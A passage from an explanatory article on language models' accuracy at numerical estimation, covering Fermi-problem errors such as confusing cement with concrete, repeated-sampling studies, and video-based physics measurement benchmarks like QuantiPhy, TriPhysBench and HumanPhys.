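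3. The canyon's volume is about 4.17 trillion cubic metres, so the concrete would fill about 0.3% of it.

The table shows how different mistakes would change the answer.

| Change | Share of the canyon filled |
|---|---|
| None | 0.328% |
| The division comes out 1% too high | 0.331% |
| Concrete contains 0.35 tonnes of cement per cubic metre | 0.281% |
| The canyon's volume is ten times too large | 0.033% |
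| The 4.1 billion tonnes are taken as the weight of the concrete | 0.041% |

The arithmetic slip changes the answer less than a reasonable disagreement about the recipe for concrete would. A tenfold error in the volume ruins the answer, and so does confusing cement with concrete, which weighs about 2.4 tonnes per cubic metre.

Sentinel's unnamed model, whose estimate was about six times too low, seems to have made that last mistake. It had written its calculation as a short program in a language designed for ranges of values, so ordinary software could do the arithmetic exactly. Changing only the weight of concrete in that program, to 28 billion tonnes, gives about 0.3%. The program also could not correct the overconfidence that Epstein and colleagues measured, because it could only work with the ranges the model gave it.

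### Asking thirty times

If a model's estimates were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, averaging many answers to the same question would remove much of the error. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested this in a November 2026 study. They collected 2.51 million answers to 529 REALFP questions from their 15 open models, with thinking modes turned off. Each model answered most questions about 350 times.

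They divided the error of each answer, in orders of magnitude, into three parts:

error = μ + c + u

Here μ is the model's average error over all questions, c is the further error that all its answers to one question share, and u is the error that varies between answers to the same question. If A is the variance of c across questions and B is the average variance of u, the shared part accounts for a fraction ρ = A/(A + B) of the variance. For the median model, ρ was 0.906, so a model that estimates world concrete production at 4 billion tonnes will usually give about the same figure each time it is asked.

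That leaves little error for averaging to remove. In terms of squared error, thirty answers are equivalent to only 30/(1 + 29ρ) = 1.1 independent ones. Averaging thirty answers on a logarithmic scale reduced the average error by a median of 1.7% and at most 5.4%. If the errors on each question had been equally likely to go either way, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

Letting the models discuss their answers in groups of five didn't help much either. After two rounds of revision, the spread of answers within a group had fallen by 93%, but the error they shared was almost unchanged.

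All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, with estimates drawn towards about a million. When the true answer was ten times larger, a model's estimate was typically only three to six times larger. Avoiding extreme guesses is sensible for someone who knows little about a quantity, so this pattern isn't necessarily a fault. Mistakes in the reference answers could also contribute to it. The pattern explains only about 17% of the shared error. Even after the researchers allowed for it, models tended to be wrong in the same direction on the same questions.

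Fortuna and Bertalanič then tried to correct the estimates. They fitted a straight line relating the logarithm of a model's estimate to the logarithm of the true answer, using nine tenths of the questions, and applied it to the rest. This removed the overall bias but not the error specific to each question. The correction uses only the final number, so it can't fix a mistake such as confusing cement with concrete.

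Fortuna and Bertalanič also tested exact arithmetic directly, with five models. Each model had to list the factors in its estimate, and a program multiplied them. The average error grew by 0.54 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 3.5, and the share of answers off by more than a factor of 100 rose from 51.5% to 66.9%. They explain that multiplying several wrong factors can produce a larger error than making a single wrong guess.

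This doesn't show that correct multiplication makes estimates worse, because the new prompt also made models commit to a list of factors at the start of the reply, whereas otherwise they could give one number that seemed about right. But if bad multiplication had been the main problem, the calculator should have clearly improved the estimates. Adding a fixed list of reference values, such as the world's population and the density of water, made the results even worse.

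These findings may not hold for larger models that reason before answering. Only four of the models had more than 15 billion parameters, none was a closed commercial model, and each reply could use at most 1,024 tokens. Larger models are probably somewhat more accurate. The frontier model that Sentinel tested on nearly the same questions was typically off by a factor of six, compared with nine for the best of these 15. We don't know how much of such a model's remaining error would be the same each time it answered a question. With more room to reason, a model might account for cement being only one ingredient of concrete.

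### Measuring a moving ball

Fermi problems depend heavily on memory, but a model can also make mistakes when it is given the relevant information. In *QuantiPhy*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested this with 3,355 questions about 569 short videos. Each question gives one fact about an object's size, speed or acceleration and asks for another measurement. Questions about scenes with depth also give some distances from the camera.

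For example, suppose a model has to find the speed of the orange billiard ball in a video, given that the balls are 57.4 mm across. If a ball is 20 pixels wide, each pixel represents 57.4 ÷ 20 = 2.87 mm. If the orange ball moves 300 pixels in a second, its speed is 300 × 2.87 = 861 mm per second, or about 86 cm per second. The hard part is measuring the pixels, since the arithmetic is just one division and one multiplication.

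The score compares an answer's relative error with ten limits, from 90% down to 5%, and gives 10 points out of 100 for each limit the error is below. An answer that is 25% off scores 70. An answer twice the true value scores nothing, while one half the true value scores 40, so overestimating by a given factor loses more points than underestimating by the same factor. The best model, ChatGPT-5.1, averaged 53.1 over the four kinds of question, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 49.6. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 22.8. People who judged the videos by eye averaged 55.6, although software that measures pixels accurately could in principle do far better.

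To test what the models relied on, Li and colleagues asked 161 of the questions under different conditions. They removed the video, or kept it and multiplied the given value by a factor between 0.001 and 700. If the balls are a hundred times wider, the same movement on screen means a speed a hundred times higher. They also guided the models through four steps: measure the known object in pixels, work out the scale, measure the other object, and convert.

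| Model | Video and true fact | Video removed | Fact altered | Four guided steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1 | 56.1 | 39.0 | 15.4 | 27.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.9 | 46.1 | 29.9 | 49.8 |
| Grok 4.1 | 47.5 | 44.3 | 31.6 | 39.5 |
| ChatGPT-5 | 34.2 | 50.8 | 29.6 | 53.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.4 | 16.6 | 11.6 | 25.9 |

Without the video, Grok did only slightly worse and ChatGPT-5 did better. Li and colleagues conclude that the models rely more on what they remember about typical sizes and speeds than on what they are shown. Puyin Li calls them "very successful guessers" in Stanford HAI's *AI Can't Do Physics Well* (2026).

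The evidence for guessing is good, but the models don't ignore the video completely. ChatGPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both lost about 15 points or more without it. The results with altered facts are harder to interpret, because a sensible reader may take an absurd figure for a typing error. On the project's website, Li and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5.1 once accepted that a car was 5,670 m long and used that figure consistently. They treat this as a failure to notice an impossible size, but using the given figure is also how a model gets the altered questions right. In other cases, GPT-5.1 gave the textbook value of gravity for a falling object even when the video implied a different acceleration. This is clearer evidence that it relied on memory.

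Guided steps lowered the scores of 18 of the 21 models. Written steps help with long sums because each step is easy, but here two of the four steps require pixel measurements that many models can't make reliably. Errors in those measurements carry through to the answer, even if the final multiplication is accurate.

### Looking up the facts

A search engine can supply a missing quantity that someone has published. It could help with the Grand Canyon question, since the US Geological Survey reports the world's cement production and the National Park Service gives the canyon's volume. But the person or model searching still has to recognise that the cement figure needs converting.

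In Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TriPhysBench*, six models answered 410 questions about videos of physical events, with both web search and Python. Some questions required measurements from the video, such as the speed of a hand. Others described what happens in the video but left out facts such as an object's mass. The best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, scored 50.4% overall. A language model also rated parts of each written solution separately, and those ratings almost match the three parts of an estimate:

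| Model and type of question | Quantities | Formula | Numerical working | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, measurements from video | 42% | 93% | 62% | 43% |
| GPT-5.5, missing facts | 54% | 91% | 71% | 46% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, measurements from video | 49% | 90% | 63% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, missing facts | 59% | 93% | 75% | 60% |

The models nearly always chose a suitable formula but often used the wrong quantities. Sun and colleagues examined three models more closely and found serious faults in the quantities in 56% to 92% of solutions, depending on the model and type of question, and in the formula in 6% to 34%. Access to search evidently doesn't ensure that a model finds the right fact and applies it to the right object.

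The models also lost marks for their numerical working, even though all of them could run Python. That rating covers how a solution gets from its inputs to its result, so it measures more than arithmetic. A model may also lose marks for its quantities if it makes a reasonable assumption that differs from the one in the reference solution, such as the mass of a hand.

### Rebuilding the scene

Exact computation can help more when it also makes the measurements. *SceneRuler* (He, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a video into a simple three-dimensional model of the scene. GPT-6.1 Sol identifies the objects, what supports them and which law of motion each one follows. Ordinary software then finds the sizes, positions and speeds that best match the objects' outlines in every frame. A falling ball helps to set the scale, because gravity determines how many metres it falls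 in a given time. Finally, GPT-6.1 Sol uses the video and the reconstruction to give an answer.

On 158 QuantiPhy questions with public answers, this system scored 70.9. The newest model that answered directly, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 62.4. Models have therefore improved considerably since the original test, although that test didn't use the same set of questions.

The reconstruction's advantage is less certain than it looks from the scores. Gemini left 11 questions unanswered, and these were scored as zero. If it had done as well on them as on the others, it would have scored about 67. The main comparison also has no score for GPT-6.1 Sol answering directly, so we can't tell how much of the remaining lead comes from using a different model.

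The software can at least identify when the video and the given facts are enough to determine an answer. They were enough for 47 questions, on which the system's final answers scored 78.1, against 67.9 on the rest. This check is useful because a model's own confidence is often a poor guide to its accuracy.

A more elaborate reconstruction isn't always better. The system in *PhysMind* (2026) builds detailed meshes of objects and tracks them through the video, but it scored only 42.3 on the same questions. He and colleagues point out that the system gets its scale from a learned depth estimate instead of the fact stated in the question. It also fell back on a direct answer for 68 of the 158 questions.

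Simulating what happens next has a similar weakness, because a program can run every line exactly and still simulate physically impossible events if its physics is wrong. In *PhysCodeBench* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote simulations of moving objects, and those that ran failed about two thirds of the applicable checks for conservation of momentum or energy. A system of several agents that corrected its own work passed 81.4% of these checks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and newer models may do better.

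### Training on measurements

Tuning can improve a model's measurements if the training data contain accurate answers. In *HumanPhys*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested models on physical measurements involving people, such as how far apart they stand, how fast they walk and how often they blink. The labels for about 377,000 training examples came mostly from sensors, existing annotations and computer-generated scenes.

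Fine-tuning the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B on these examples raised its score from 26.7 to 74.1. GPT-6 Sol scored 50.3 without special training, and volunteers scored 52.5. The people and scenes in the test did not appear in the training data, but the questions were of the same kinds. On two other tests of spatial reasoning, the fine-tuned model lost about 7 and 12 points. Adding broader spatial data to the training recovered most or all of those losses. Reinforcement learning with the test's scoring rules as the reward raised the score only from 26.7 to 39.6.

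Sun and colleagues trained a larger Qwen model on complete solutions, including the searches and calculations. Its score on questions about new videos rose by 17.7% to 58.2%, compared with 51.1% for GPT-5.5. They used only 300 training questions, so a model can learn something about choosing and using quantities from few examples.

Neither experiment shows that training on videos would help with the Grand Canyon. A model can learn to judge distance better from thousands of measured scenes, but a Fermi problem may depend on one fact that the model has never learned or has confused with another. Similarly, Kalyan and colleagues found in 2021 that training on artificial Fermi problems did little to improve performance on real ones.

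Zhang and colleagues also tested tools without further training. They gave GPT-6 Sol a calculator, a mathematical model of the camera, and a program that reconstructs three-dimensional geometry from images. Its average score on 1,050 questions rose from 41.2 to 56.6. Scores rose most on questions about how a camera had moved through an empty room, from 42.3 to 75.2, but only from 41.7 to 47.1 on questions about distances between people. The camera tool came with calibration data that the model otherwise lacked, and the geometry program is itself a learned network, so these gains came from better information as well as better calculation.
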